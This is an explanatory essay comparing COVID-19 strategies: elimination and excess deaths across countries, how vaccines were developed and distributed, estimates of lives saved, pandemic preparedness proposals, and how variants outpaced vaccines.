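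According to *Lessons learned and lessons missed*, deaths in the first year of the pandemic were 3–6% below the expected level in Australia and New Zealand, and 15–20% above it in England and Wales. This gap opened before vaccines could have caused it. Deaths could fall below the expected level because border closures and distancing also prevented influenza and other infections.

In early 2022, when New Zealand let the virus in, about 95% of people over 60 had received two vaccine doses. Deaths then rose only a little. Plank, Senanayake and Lyon (2025), in *Estimating excess mortality during the Covid-19 pandemic in Aotearoa New Zealand*, put the excess for 2020 to 2023 at 2.0%, or 2,849 deaths, compared with close to 10% in many similar countries. They raised their estimate from 0.7% after a new census showed that the country had fewer very old people than they had thought, and therefore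 fewer expected deaths. The result also depends on the baseline years they use, and ranges from 316 fewer deaths than expected to 4,073 more. Even the highest figure is about 80 per 100,000 people, less than a third of the excess in England and Wales by the end of 2022.

Australia had given two doses to 80% of people aged 16 and over by early November 2021, shortly before most of the country opened up. Taiwan relaxed its rules in April 2022, when nearly 80% of the population had two doses, though coverage was lower among the oldest people. Two large waves followed, and *COVID-19 Vaccination Reporting and Adverse Event Analysis in Taiwan* cites an estimate of 144 excess deaths per 100,000 by September 2023. *Lessons learned from Taiwan’s response to the COVID-19 pandemic* suggests that the early measures delayed the epidemic rather than averted it, which fairly describes all three countries.

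### The exits of Hong Kong and mainland China

Hong Kong held the virus off for about as long as New Zealand did. Adults could get a free vaccine from 26 February 2021, and by the start of 2022, 64% of the population had received two doses, according to *Real-world COVID-19 vaccine effectiveness against the Omicron BA.2 variant*. But two-dose coverage was lowest among the people most likely to die. *COVID-19 Mortality and Vaccine Coverage* (Smith, Hakim and colleagues, 2022) reports coverage of 18% among people over 80, and another study puts it at about 25%.

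Omicron reached Hong Kong in January 2022, when almost nobody there had immunity from an earlier infection. Daily deaths peaked at 37.7 per million people, compared with 2.1 in New Zealand. The comparison ends in March, only weeks into New Zealand's wave, but that can't account for an 18-fold difference. By the end of July, 9,290 people in Hong Kong had died of COVID-19. *Comparison of excess deaths and laboratory-confirmed COVID-19 deaths* (Xin, Law and colleagues, 2025) estimates that total deaths in 2022 were 27% higher than expected, an excess of 184 per 100,000 people.

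Success in keeping the virus out may have contributed to the failure. *Comparison of control and transmission of COVID-19 across epidemic waves* argues that two years of control, and the government's intention to continue containment regardless of vaccine uptake, reduced the urgency of vaccinating older people. An 85-year-old in a city without COVID-19 could easily think the vaccine was riskier than the disease. Singapore treated containment as temporary, until vulnerable people were vaccinated, and had a much lower death rate in its Omicron wave.

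Mainland China dropped its zero-COVID policy on 7 December 2022, at the start of winter. Official surveillance suggests that about nine in ten people caught the virus within weeks. A billion people were fully vaccinated by September 2021, but only about two-thirds of people over 80 were by late November 2022. China's vaccines were also weaker than the foreign mRNA vaccines, which the government did not authorise for its own citizens. *Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID* (Fung, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that two doses of CoronaVac, a leading Chinese vaccine, cut the risk of death among people over 80 by 55% before Omicron.

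Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how many people died. Officials reported about 81,000 deaths in hospital up to 30 January 2023. The four national studies in Fung and colleagues' review estimate between 0.71 and 1.87 million excess deaths, all without access to national death records. One surveyed families about recent deaths. The others relied on obituaries, on how often people searched online for words related to mourning and funerals, or on both. Each method has weaknesses. For example, academics whose universities publish obituaries get better medical care than most people, and search habits change.

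The studies also cover different periods and age groups. *Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Huang, Li and Yin, 2023) gives the lowest estimate, subtracting 2.2 million expected deaths from 2.9 million actual deaths over three months. *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* (Xiao and colleagues, 2023) gives the highest, subtracting 1.3 million from 3.2 million over two months, and includes only people aged 30 and over. Its uncertainty range is 0.71 to 4.43 million excess deaths. The best direct evidence comes from one district of Shanghai, where researchers with access to death records counted 20,990 deaths in two and a half months, compared with an expected 7,651. That makes the official figure implausible as a measure of the whole toll, but data from one district can't establish the national total.

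### What a delay is worth

Suppose *D*₀ people would die if a country opened its border with no defences. If a share *c* of vulnerable people have a vaccine that reduces their risk of death by a share *e*, the toll is roughly

*D* = *D*₀(1 − *ce*)

With a vaccine that prevents 90% of deaths, 95% coverage reduces the toll to about 15% of *D*₀, while 18% coverage reduces it only to 84%. With a vaccine that prevents 55% of deaths, two-thirds coverage reduces it to 63%. The formula ignores better treatments and overcrowded hospitals, but it shows that the value of a delay depends on both its length and how much protection people build in the meantime. The length limits coverage, *c*, since a country that had opened in January 2021 could have vaccinated hardly anyone. Hong Kong and New Zealand both had roughly a year to vaccinate, but used it very differently. The same relation would apply to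 delaying access to a dangerous AI capability.

Delaying the virus still had some benefit in places that used the time badly. Hong Kong had 184 excess deaths per 100,000 people in 2022 and none before that, compared with 268 per 100,000 in England and Wales over three years. The highest central estimate for China is about 133 per 100,000, although China's population is younger than Britain's. Huang and colleagues estimate that zero-COVID prevented 1.48 million deaths before it ended, and a net 767,000 after subtracting deaths in the exit wave. The net figure also depends on internet search data, so it is uncertain whether the policy reduced deaths overall.

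### Islands, income and the choice of comparison

Boyd and colleagues compared strategies across 193 countries and territories. In the five with an explicit elimination strategy (Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan), age-standardised excess mortality in 2020 and 2021 averaged −2.1 per 100,000, compared with 166.5 in the other 188. Much of this gap reflects wealth, because the larger group includes the world's poorest countries. The average for high-income countries was 27.8, so the advantage of elimination looks closer to 30 deaths per 100,000 than to 170.

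Geography explains some of the rest. Excess mortality averaged 64.8 on islands and 194.3 elsewhere. Islands that kept their borders closed for longer tended to have lower mortality (a correlation of −0.62), but in other countries the correlation was only −0.13. Even on islands, the link weakened and lost statistical significance when the researchers accounted for government corruption, using data from only 19 islands. One possible reason is that competent governments close their borders effectively and also do many other things well. Some countries also did better or worse than their geography would suggest. The United Kingdom did not keep mortality low despite being an island country, while Mongolia has long land borders with Russia and China and had fewer deaths than expected over the two years.

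Researchers also disagree about which countries belong in the elimination group. Earlier studies that favoured elimination counted Japan and South Korea, and sometimes Iceland. Boyd and colleagues leave them out because their governments never adopted zero transmission as a goal. The choice matters because South Korea had the largest shortfall in deaths of the 30 countries that De Nicola and Kauermann studied, at 9.1%. If South Korea counts as an eliminator, its result strengthens the case for elimination. If it doesn't, its result suggests that very good testing and tracing can achieve as much without closing the border completely. Classifying countries by how few cases they had makes elimination look successful almost by definition. The data also stop at the end of 2021, so they include China's success with elimination but end before China abandoned it.

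### The costs of closed borders

Boyd and colleagues found no consistent link between border closures and economic growth, and conclude that strict closures may not significantly harm economies. But in the richest third of countries, those with long closures had growth of −0.9% in 2019–20, on a measure that averages over five years, compared with 1.2% for those with short closures. The following year the figures were 0.1% and 2.0%. These countries differed in many other ways, including how much they depended on tourism, so this doesn't prove that closures caused the slower growth, but it is a reason not to assume that closures have no economic cost.

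National income also leaves out much of what people lost. New Zealand and Australia limited how many of their own citizens could come home because quarantine rooms were scarce, and for a time New Zealand allocated the rooms by lottery. International human rights law protects people against arbitrary denial of entry to their own country. Families missed births and funerals. In return, people inside the border spent much of 2020 and 2021 going to work, school and restaurants with little risk of infection, while much of Europe was under restrictions. The burden of the border limits fell heavily on a minority, so the majority can easily underrate it. China imposed much harsher restrictions, confining most of Shanghai's 25 million people to their homes for about two months in spring 2022.

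No country could have kept the virus out indefinitely. *Royal Commission of Inquiry COVID 19 Lessons Learned 2026* (2026) describes how elimination became harder in New Zealand as far more transmissible variants arrived and people grew tired of restrictions. The country failed to eliminate a Delta outbreak that began in August 2021 and gave up the strategy by the end of the year. By then it had vaccinated most of its adults, so it no longer needed to keep the virus out. The commission endorsed the strategy but recommended that a future government present it as temporary, according to Science Media Centre's *Covid inquiry phase two*. An end date would give older people a reason to get vaccinated in time, which those in Hong Kong lacked.

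### Sweden's low long-run toll

Sweden kept most schools and businesses open in 2020 and had far more deaths that year than its neighbours. *Excess mortality in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden during the COVID-19 pandemic* estimates 75 excess deaths per 100,000 in Sweden in 2020. In 2022 the other three countries had an excess instead, of 52 per 100,000 in Denmark, 88 in Norway and 130 in Finland. By the end of that year the cumulative excess death rates had converged. Lindström (2024), in *Sweden’s excess mortality in 2020–2022 and reporting in the media*, counts 11,897 excess deaths in Sweden and 6,089 in Norway, which has about half as many people.

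One possible explanation is that the people who died in Sweden in 2020 were so frail that they would have died soon anyway, in which case deaths should later have fallen below the trend. Chen and colleagues looked for this pattern in 34 countries and found a statistically significant effect only in Greece, Latvia and Poland. Sweden's cumulative excess kept rising until 2024. De Nicola and Kauermann mention other advantages the Nordic countries shared, including fast vaccination, strong health systems and low population density. These help explain why Sweden did better than Britain, but not why its neighbours lost most of their lead.

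The comparison with Australia is more awkward for supporters of elimination. By the end of 2024 Australia had 158 excess deaths per 100,000 and Sweden 169, a difference well within the margin of error. Some of Australia's excess may come from the method. Its death rate had been falling by about 2% a year, and Chen and colleagues assume that this would have continued without the pandemic. If the decline would instead have slowed to 1% a year, expected deaths over five years would be about 100 per 100,000 higher, which would remove most of the excess. Sweden's estimate depends on the same kind of assumption, so it could fall too.

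How these countries rank on deaths doesn't closely follow how strict their measures were or whether they pursued elimination. Denmark never sealed itself off as New Zealand did, yet it had slightly fewer deaths than expected over the five years. The advantage of delaying infections is clearest up to the point when vaccines became available, and it becomes harder to measure with every year after that. Even if national death totals later drew closer together, a person in their seventies had a much better chance of surviving the virus if they caught it in 2022 with two or three vaccine doses than in 2020 with none.

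## Vaccines were designed fast and delivered slowly

The countries that kept the virus out were waiting for a vaccine, and designing it took hardly any of that time. Moderna, an American company, and scientists at the US National Institutes of Health settled on their design two days after the virus's genome appeared online. Another 498 days passed before half of American adults had received a full course of any COVID-19 vaccine.

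| Step | Date | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Genome posted online | 11 January 2020 | – |
| Moderna's vaccine designed | 13 January 2020 | 2 |
| First dose given to a volunteer | 16 March 2020 | 63 |
| Final large trial begins | 27 July 2020 | 133 |
| US emergency authorisation | 18 December 2020 | 144 |
| Half of US adults fully vaccinated | 25 May 2021 | 158 |

Human trials and authorisation took 277 of the 500 days. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech, who also made an mRNA vaccine, got authorisation only a week before Moderna. Poor countries waited much longer for doses. On 8 December 2021, 68.8% of people in high-income countries were fully vaccinated, compared with 3.6% in low-income ones (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022, *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*).

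### Years of research behind a two-day design

A messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccine gives the body's cells instructions for making one of the virus's proteins, which the immune system learns to recognise. Scientists can target a new virus by changing the instructions while keeping most of the production process. For COVID-19, they already knew from research on SARS and MERS which protein to choose and how to alter it to hold the right shape. Moderna developed a MERS vaccine candidate in 2017, according to The Daily Beast's *For-Profit Science Can’t Save Us From the Next Pandemic*. The Pentagon's research agency awarded the company up to $24.6 million for mRNA technology in 2013.

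A virus from a less familiar family could have taken far longer. Decades of work on HIV had produced no approved vaccine by 2020.

Earlier research also shortened the first trials. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the US Congress's auditors, explains that some companies used data from other vaccines built on the same technology, or ran certain animal studies alongside the human trials. All of them still checked safety and immune response in a small group before moving to thousands of volunteers.

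The final trial was harder to shorten, because researchers had to wait for volunteers to catch the virus. Half of them received the vaccine and half a placebo, and everyone went back to normal life. With groups of equal size, the vaccine's efficacy is

*e* = 1 − *c*(vaccine)/*c*(placebo)

where *c* is the number of people in each group who fall ill. Moderna's trial counted 11 cases in one group and 185 in the other, which gives 94%. About 1.2% of the 15,000 people on the placebo had to fall ill to produce that result. If 0.5% of them fall ill each month, this takes two and a half months, but at 0.1% it takes a year. The American trials finished quickly partly because the American outbreak was so bad. Researchers also followed volunteers for about two months to look for side effects.

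### How Operation Warp Speed worked

A company normally waits for good trial results before it builds a factory, because most vaccine candidates fail. This is sensible for the company, but the delay does great harm to everyone else. Conversable Economist's *Some Economics of Pandemic Vaccination* (2023), summarising an essay by Scott Duke Kominers and Alex Tabarrok, notes that vaccine makers capture a very small share of the benefits, so they have too little reason to hurry. Operation Warp Speed, which the US health and defence departments announced on 15 May 2020, moved much of the risk of investing early to the government.

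The US government ordered vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. GAO's *COVID-19 Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021) describes $12.8 billion in contracts with six companies for an initial 600 million doses and related development. Moderna got $430 million in April 2020, mainly for trials, and a $1.2 billion contract for 100 million doses in August. The government paid in stages as the company met its targets, without waiting for authorisation, and promised an extra $3 a dose if authorisation came by the end of January 2021. This money let companies start large-scale production while their trials were still running. If a vaccine failed, the government could cancel the contract and pay only for work already done.

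It also backed three technologies, with two companies for each: mRNA, a harmless virus that carries genetic instructions into cells, and a protein made in a factory. By late March 2021 the FDA had authorised three of the six vaccines: both mRNA vaccines and one from Janssen, part of Johnson & Johnson. Sanofi, which had a $1.8 billion contract, hadn't begun its final trial. The six projects were not fully independent, because one contractor, Emergent BioSolutions, made the active ingredient for both Janssen and AstraZeneca. A mix-up at its Baltimore plant spoiled about 15 million doses' worth of Janssen's vaccine.

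Pfizer's success is evidence against crediting Warp Speed with the whole achievement. The company accepted no American money for development and agreed to be paid only for authorised doses that it delivered, yet it finished first. It did have a guaranteed order worth $1.95 billion, and BioNTech had German government funding. Warp Speed probably did more for Moderna, which had never brought a product to market, and for the volume of doses available in early 2021.

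The US government had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020 and at least $20 billion by mid-March 2021. *Global return-on-investment of COVID-19 vaccines in the first year* estimates that developing, making and delivering the vaccines cost $79.4 billion worldwide through 2021 (Benjamin, Barnsley and colleagues, 2026).

### Doses that waited for arms

Warp Speed's goal was 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021. Officials predicted that 20 million Americans would get a first dose by the end of December. About 2.8 million did, although the government had distributed more than 12 million doses.

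So the immediate problem was local. State officials told GAO that they often didn't know how many doses they would receive or when, which made it hard to hire staff or book appointments. GAO had asked in September 2020 for a national distribution plan with a timetable. Congress didn't approve most of the money states needed for vaccination until late December. Delivery then improved quickly, and by 27 March 2021 clinics had given 148 million of the 181 million doses distributed.

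### Shortages of materials and staff

Production was also behind schedule. Companies had released 63.7 million doses by 31 January, about a third of what they had promised for the end of March. Representatives of one factory told GAO that it waited 4 to 12 weeks for chemicals and other supplies that had usually been ready to ship within a week. Trained staff were scarce too, and Warp Speed officials asked for 16 Defense Department employees to work in quality control at two plants until the plants could hire their own.

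The US government used the Defense Production Act, which lets it move an order to the front of a supplier's queue, for 18 supply contracts. This helped the companies it favoured but didn't increase the supply of filters or chemicals in the short run, so other buyers had to wait. In April 2021 the head of the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker, publicly asked President Biden to let raw materials out of the United States.

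### Why COVAX fell short

The Serum Institute was also the main early supplier to COVAX, an international scheme to buy vaccines jointly and share them fairly. COVAX aimed to vaccinate 20% of people in poorer countries by the end of 2021. It was still raising money in 2020 when rich governments signed their contracts, so its orders came after theirs. India then halted exports during its own Delta wave in spring 2021. Watson and colleagues also mention that some companies broke their contracts with COVAX, and that some doses arrived unpredictably or close to expiry.

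By April 2021 the United States had bought 1.2 billion doses for about 265 million adults. It had ordered from six companies because nobody knew which vaccines would work. That was a sensible precaution for one country, but many rich countries did the same, and together they claimed most of the early supply.

In Watson and colleagues' model, 41 countries missed the 20% target, and meeting it would have saved about 157,000 lives. That is far fewer than the millions that vaccines saved elsewhere, partly because low-income countries have young populations and partly because the target was low. Reaching the WHO's target of 40% everywhere would have saved about 599,000. Dividing doses more fairly from the start might have saved more. USC Schaeffer Center's *COVID-19 Vaccination Campaign Saved 2.4 Million Lives* reports an estimate that 670,000 more lives would have been saved by August 2021 if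 141 countries had shared doses in proportion to population. The same researchers calculate that this would have reduced the campaign's economic value by $1.8 trillion, but only because they assign a higher value to a life in a richer country.

### Ample supply and falling demand

In mid-April 2021 Americans were getting more than 3 million doses a day. By July they were getting fewer than a million, and supply was no longer the limit. The government had expected to have enough vaccine for 287 million people, more than the adult population, by the end of May. On 13 April federal agencies recommended pausing the use of Janssen's vaccine after six reports of a rare and severe blood clot. The timing makes the pause a possible cause of the decline, but most Americans were getting one of the other two vaccines.

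The more important reason is that most people who were eager for a vaccine had already had one. By the end of March 2022, 69.7% of eligible Americans were fully vaccinated (Sah, Vilches and colleagues, 2022, *Estimating the impact of vaccination on reducing COVID-19 burden*). Many of the rest distrusted the vaccine or the people recommending it, and others found it hard to get time off work, so more factories would have made little difference to them.

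### How many lives the vaccines saved

Published estimates of how many deaths vaccines prevented differ by a factor of eight. Watson and colleagues fitted a transmission model to 185 countries and territories, excluding China, and then ran it again without vaccines. They estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in the first year of vaccination when they fitted the model to officially reported COVID-19 deaths. When they used excess deaths, they estimated 19.8 million, or 63% of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred.

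A Stanford-led team under the epidemiologist John Ioannidis estimated that vaccination prevented only 2.5 million deaths over a much longer period, up to October 2024. HealthDay's *Study Estimates COVID-19 Vaccinations Prevented More Than 2.5 Million Deaths* (2025) gives a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million and one death prevented for every 5,400 doses. Nine in ten of the people saved were 60 or older, according to The Washington Times (2025). Researchers at the Schaeffer Center instead compared vaccination with observed excess deaths.

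| Estimate | Lives saved | Period | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson and colleagues, excess deaths | 19.8 million | December 2020 to December 2021 | Transmission model |
| Watson and colleagues, reported deaths | 14.4 million | December 2020 to December 2021 | Transmission model |
| Ioannidis and colleagues | 2.5 million | 2020 to October 2024 | Direct protection only |
| USC Schaeffer Center | 2.4 million | January to August 2021 | Statistical analysis of excess deaths in 141 countries |

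Simpler models leave out both excess deaths and the people whom vaccination protects indirectly by slowing the spread. Benjamin and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the higher estimate, attribute the gap between the estimates to these omissions. These can't be the main reason, because in the model of Watson and colleagues, about 15.5 million of the 19.8 million people were saved by their own vaccination, which is still six times as many lives as Ioannidis found.

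Most of the disagreement must therefore be about how many vaccinated people would otherwise have caught the virus before they had any immunity, and how many of those would have died. Suppose 600 million people over 60 were vaccinated before any infection, half would otherwise have caught the virus, and the vaccine prevented 75% of deaths. If the virus kills 1% of people over 60 who catch it without immunity, vaccines saved 2.25 million of them, and if it kills 3%, vaccines saved 6.75 million. These values are illustrative, but the estimate depends heavily on a fatality rate that nobody has measured well in most of the world.

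Watson and colleagues assume that without vaccines people would have mixed as much as they did in 2021, when many countries were relaxing restrictions because of the vaccines. This probably makes their estimate too high. Adding the 19.8 million deaths they estimate vaccines prevented to the deaths that did occur gives almost 38 million by December 2021, more than the 35 million in the illustrative model of a world with no response. Delta was more contagious and more dangerous than the virus in that model, so the figure isn't impossible. But people who saw deaths on that scale would surely have stayed at home more, as Americans did in spring 2020.

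The lowest estimates look too low, however. Hong Kong, where few of the oldest people were vaccinated, had 184 excess deaths per 100,000 people in 2022. In New Zealand, where most were, even the highest estimate is about 80 for all of 2020 to 2023. Hong Kong is more crowded, which may explain some of the difference. But a gap of 100 per 100,000 across the 1.2 billion people in high-income countries would come to 1.2 million lives in a single wave of Omicron, which is half of Ioannidis's worldwide total. The true number of lives saved is probably between the lowest and highest estimates, and well into the millions.

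The investment was worthwhile on any of these estimates. Benjamin and colleagues calculate a return of between $60 and $809 for each dollar spent, depending on how they value health. They use the estimate that vaccines saved 19.8 million people. If vaccines saved 2.4 million instead and all the benefits shrank in proportion, the lower return would still be about $6.

### What could make the next vaccine faster

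Starting vaccination a few weeks earlier can save many lives during a wave. In Brazil, *Estimating the impact of implementation and timing of the COVID-19 vaccination programme* found that vaccines saved 58,000 people over 60 in the first seven months, and that an earlier start could have saved another 47,000. A model of Rio de Janeiro, *Impacts of a delayed and slow-paced vaccination on cases and deaths*, suggests that starting ten days earlier and vaccinating about 25% faster would have prevented around 15,000 deaths.

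Since trials took the most time, some economists and ethicists propose human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately expose vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers to the virus. Conversable Economist's *Prepping for the Next Pandemic* (2025) quotes Tabarrok's estimate that 50 to 100 participants may be enough, with results in weeks or months. Such a small trial can't reveal rare side effects, and ethical trials would recruit young, healthy people, whose results show little about how well a vaccine protects an 85-year-old. Tabarrok accepts that challenge trials can't fully replace ordinary ones. Challenge trials also need preparation, including a safe dose of the virus and an approved protocol. Britain's first COVID-19 challenge study exposed its volunteers in March 2021, after mass vaccination had begun. Even if a trial had produced results sooner, in autumn 2020, few doses would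 have been ready to use.

A vaccine library would shorten the earlier stages, because researchers would already have developed candidates for the most threatening viruses and taken them through small trials. In 2018 Gouglas and colleagues estimated that doing this for 11 viruses on a WHO list would cost $2.8 billion to $3.7 billion, as Conversable Economist reports. Tabarrok thinks that if a vaccine against the first SARS virus had already been through small trials, it could have saved months in 2020. The American vaccine scientist Barney Graham has called for a broader library, with one candidate for each of 26 viral families. The next virus may not be in the library, but a vaccine for a close relative can still help, as Moderna's work on MERS did.

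None of this produces billions of doses. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2022), in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, argue that more factory capacity before the pandemic would have saved millions of lives and trillions of dollars. Idle factories lose skilled staff, so governments would have to keep the lines busy with routine vaccines or pay companies to hold capacity in reserve. A larger supply would also make hoarding less tempting. Of these proposals, standing capacity would do the most for the countries that COVAX failed to supply.

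The 100 Days Mission combines several of these ideas and aims to have a vaccine ready for authorisation and large-scale production within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international fund for vaccines, proposed it in 2021, and the G7 governments endorsed it. Barnsley and colleagues estimated in 2024 that meeting this target would have prevented about 8.3 million COVID-19 deaths, or 11 million with more investment in factories and health systems. Their model is the same type as the one behind the 19.8 million figure, so these estimates may also be too optimistic.

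A COVID-19 vaccine ready 100 days after the genome was published would have arrived on 20 April 2020, about eight months earlier than the actual schedule. Moderna had given its first volunteer a dose only five weeks before that date. By 20 April, the first waves in Lombardy, London and New York had already peaked. A vaccine that early could have prevented most later deaths, but countries would still have needed distancing or closed borders until it arrived.

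### The retreat from mRNA and preparations that outlast politicians

The US government has since withdrawn from much of its work on mRNA vaccines, the fastest vaccine technology it had. In May 2025 it cancelled an award of about $590 million for Moderna's pandemic influenza vaccines. In August the health department began to wind down 22 mRNA projects worth almost $500 million. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against infections such as COVID-19 and influenza, and said the money would go to other kinds of vaccine. Protection against infection does fade within months, but protection against severe illness lasts longer. The older methods he favoured, such as growing and killing whole viruses, are also usually slower to adapt to a new threat.

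CEPI agreed in December 2025 to put up to $54 million into the final trial of Moderna's bird flu vaccine, less than a tenth of the cancelled award. In November 2026, Benjamin and colleagues wrote that vaccine funding was still reduced, particularly in poorer countries.

In a paper summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Pandemic Preparation Without Romance* (2025), the economist Tabarrok blames the poor response to COVID-19 on ordinary political incentives: voters are short-sighted, agencies block each other, and officials fear blame. In his view, better leaders or reorganised agencies wouldn't change these incentives. The United States had already created the Department of Homeland Security to overcome such gridlock after the attacks of September 2001. He prefers temporary bodies outside the normal bureaucracy, such as Warp Speed and Britain's Vaccine Taskforce, together with preparations that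 need little political attention once they exist. These include wastewater monitoring, prediction markets, vaccine libraries and challenge trials planned in advance.

He also proposes a Pandemic Trust Fund of $250 billion in government bonds, which at 3% interest would yield $7.5 billion a year. The fund's main purpose is to give officials legal authority to spend immediately in an emergency. During the pandemic, Congress provided about $60 billion to support airline staff because airlines had experienced lobbyists who knew which committees to approach, whereas Warp Speed was new and had no such allies in Congress.

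The mRNA cancellations are a problem for this argument, because they show that a government can also abandon preparations it has already paid for. A later Congress could raid a trust fund, and no one is obliged to act on an alarm from a wastewater plant. Tabarrok (2020) anticipated part of this problem in *Pandemic Trust Fund*, where he mentions emergency hospitals that lost their funding before anyone had used them. He recommends spending a large sum at once, while the public is paying attention, on things that keep their value. Finished vaccine candidates with published trial data fit that advice better than research contracts do, since a new administration can't cancel a completed trial. Factories and trained staff fit it less well, because they need money every year.

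In *Pandemic Preparation is AI Safety* (2026), Tabarrok argues that AI makes these preparations more urgent by giving small groups something like a tutor at the laboratory bench. He expects AI to speed up vaccine research too, but warns that "faster science does not automatically mean faster defense". The COVID-19 timetable supports him, since designing Moderna's vaccine instantly would have saved two days out of 500.

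## How variants overtook vaccines and antibody drugs

In May 2021, when half of American adults were fully vaccinated, a more contagious variant, Alpha, had already replaced the version of the virus that the vaccines targeted. Manufacturers could redesign an mRNA vaccine within days, but Americans did not get an updated one until September 2022. Antibody drugs did much worse. The United States authorised six products between November 2020 and February 2022, and by the end of January 2023 it had withdrawn or suspended all six because new variants resisted them.

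### How the virus changed

SARS-CoV-2 mutates through copying errors, and a new mutation becomes permanent about every 11 days, according to *Acute SARS-CoV-2 infections harbor limited within-host diversity*. Most mutations make no difference, but a few help the virus spread, and which ones help depends on how much immunity people have. In 2020 almost everyone was susceptible, so the virus gained little from evading antibodies and a lot from becoming more contagious. FDA's *Selection of the 2026–2027 Formula for COVID-19 Vaccines* (2026) reports that the D614G mutation and then the Alpha variant made the virus more transmissible, and that immune escape became more advantageous as infections and vaccinations accumulated.

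Gradual change doesn't easily explain the largest jumps. In *Rapid epidemic expansion of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant in southern Africa*, Viana, Moyo and colleagues (2022) counted more than 30 mutations in Omicron's spike, the protein that the virus uses to enter cells and the main target of antibodies. The spike gene is about an eighth of the genome, so at one mutation every 11 days, spread evenly over the genome, 30 changes in the spike would take about seven years. The virus had been infecting people for two years. Selection favours changes in the spike, so they would take less than seven years, but Viana and colleagues also found no clear ancestor among the known variants.

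Many researchers suspect that the major variants arose during very long infections. In an ordinary infection the virus has a week or two to change, and so few particles start the next infection that most new mutations disappear by chance. Someone with a weakened immune system may carry the virus for months or even years. *Prevalence of persistent SARS-CoV-2 in a large community surveillance study* explains that mutations can then build up without being lost at each transmission, while the patient's antibodies and treatments favour the ones that escape them. Nobody has traced a major variant to a particular patient. *Accelerated SARS-CoV-2 intrahost evolution leading to distinct genotypes during chronic infection* lists undetected spread among people and undetected spread among animals as other possible origins.

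*Drivers of adaptive evolution during chronic SARS-CoV-2 infections* suggests a trade-off between evading antibodies and spreading well. It examined 27 long infections and found many of the mutations that define the major variants, but not some of those associated with worldwide spread. BA.3.2, a variant first identified in South Africa in November 2024, is consistent with this trade-off. Its spike protein has more than 70 changes compared with the variants then dominant, and antibodies neutralise it poorly, but it also binds less well to human cells. It reached about 30% of cases in some European countries without displacing its competitors.

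### The arithmetic of a takeover

Suppose infections with a new variant grow at a rate *r*₁ per day and infections with the old one at *r*₂. The ratio of new to old then grows at the difference between the two rates, *s* = *r*₁ − *r*₂, which is the new variant's growth advantage. If *p* is the new variant's share of infections and *p*₀ its share at the start, then

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = ln(*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)) + *st*

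The left side, called the log-odds of the share, rises in a straight line. A measure that slows both variants equally doesn't change *s*, so a variant can take over while total cases are falling.

In England, Omicron made up 50% of infections by 14 December 2021 and 90% by 23 December, according to *Dynamics of competing SARS-CoV-2 variants during the Omicron epidemic in England*. Its odds rose from 1 to 9 in nine days, so its advantage *s* was (ln 9)/9, or about 0.24 a day. Viana and colleagues estimated the same advantage for Gauteng, the South African province where cases first surged. At that rate a variant goes from 1% of infections to 50% in 19 days and to 99% in 38. Omicron's advantage in England was larger earlier in the month. On 7 December there were still about 12 Delta infections for each Omicron infection, which implies an advantage of about 0.35 a day over the following week.

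Immunity to earlier variants probably explains much of Omicron's advantage over Delta. *Attenuated fusogenicity and pathogenicity of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant* estimated that each person with Omicron in South Africa infected 3.3 times as many others as a person with Delta. More than 70% of people in Gauteng had antibodies by late 2021. If 70% were immune to Delta and nobody was immune to Omicron, Omicron would have had 3.3 times as many people to infect, enough to produce that ratio even if it was no more contagious in itself. Immunity is partial in practice, so the close match is a coincidence, but *The Spread of SARS-CoV-2 Variant Omicron* also concludes that immune evasion can explain the rapid growth.

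Scientists could hardly have found Omicron much faster. A common PCR test had begun to miss one of its target genes, which suggested a mutation there. South African laboratories sequenced eight samples with this result, collected from 14 to 16 November, and had the sequences on 19 November. The WHO named the variant on 26 November. England then had 18 days before Omicron caused half of its infections.

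### Why matched vaccines came late

The table compares the spread of each variant with the arrival of a vaccine designed for it. The second column gives the date health authorities named the variant or began tracking it, and the other columns refer to the United States.

| Variant | Identified | Most common from | Matching vaccine | Months from dominance to vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | December 2020 | April 2021 | None | – |
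| Delta | May 2021 | July 2021 | None | – |
| Omicron BA.1 | 26 November 2021 | Late December 2021 | None | – |
| Omicron BA.5 | April 2022 | July 2022 | 31 August 2022 | 2 |
| XBB.1.5 | October 2022 (as XBB) | January 2023 | 11 September 2023 | 8 |
| JN.1 | Late 2023 | End of 2023 | 22 August 2024 (for KP.2, a descendant) | 8 |
| LP.8.1 | January 2025 | Spring 2025 | 27 August 2025 | About 5 |
| XFG | June 2025 | Summer 2025 | Late August 2026 | About 12 |

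The original vaccines still worked well against Alpha and Delta, so there was little reason to replace them. They worked less well against Omicron, but the United States had no Omicron booster until 278 days after the WHO named the variant. Most of that delay came before the FDA chose a formula. Pfizer and Moderna had begun testing Omicron vaccines in people in January 2022, but the FDA didn't choose a formula until 30 June, when BA.5 was already displacing earlier versions of Omicron. It authorised the new boosters 62 days later.

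Since 2023 the United States has updated its vaccines once a year, in time for autumn. In 2026 an advisory panel recommended on 28 May that the vaccines target the XFG variant, and the FDA approved them in late August, according to Contagion Live's *FAQ* (2026). Pharmaceutical Executive's *FDA’s Advisory Panel Votes in Favor of Updating Covid-19 Vaccine Shots* (2026) notes that the panel relied on variant data more than a month old. The earliest known sample of another variant, PJ.2.1, dates from three days before the vote, according to a Russian news report by Yulia Savenko (2026).

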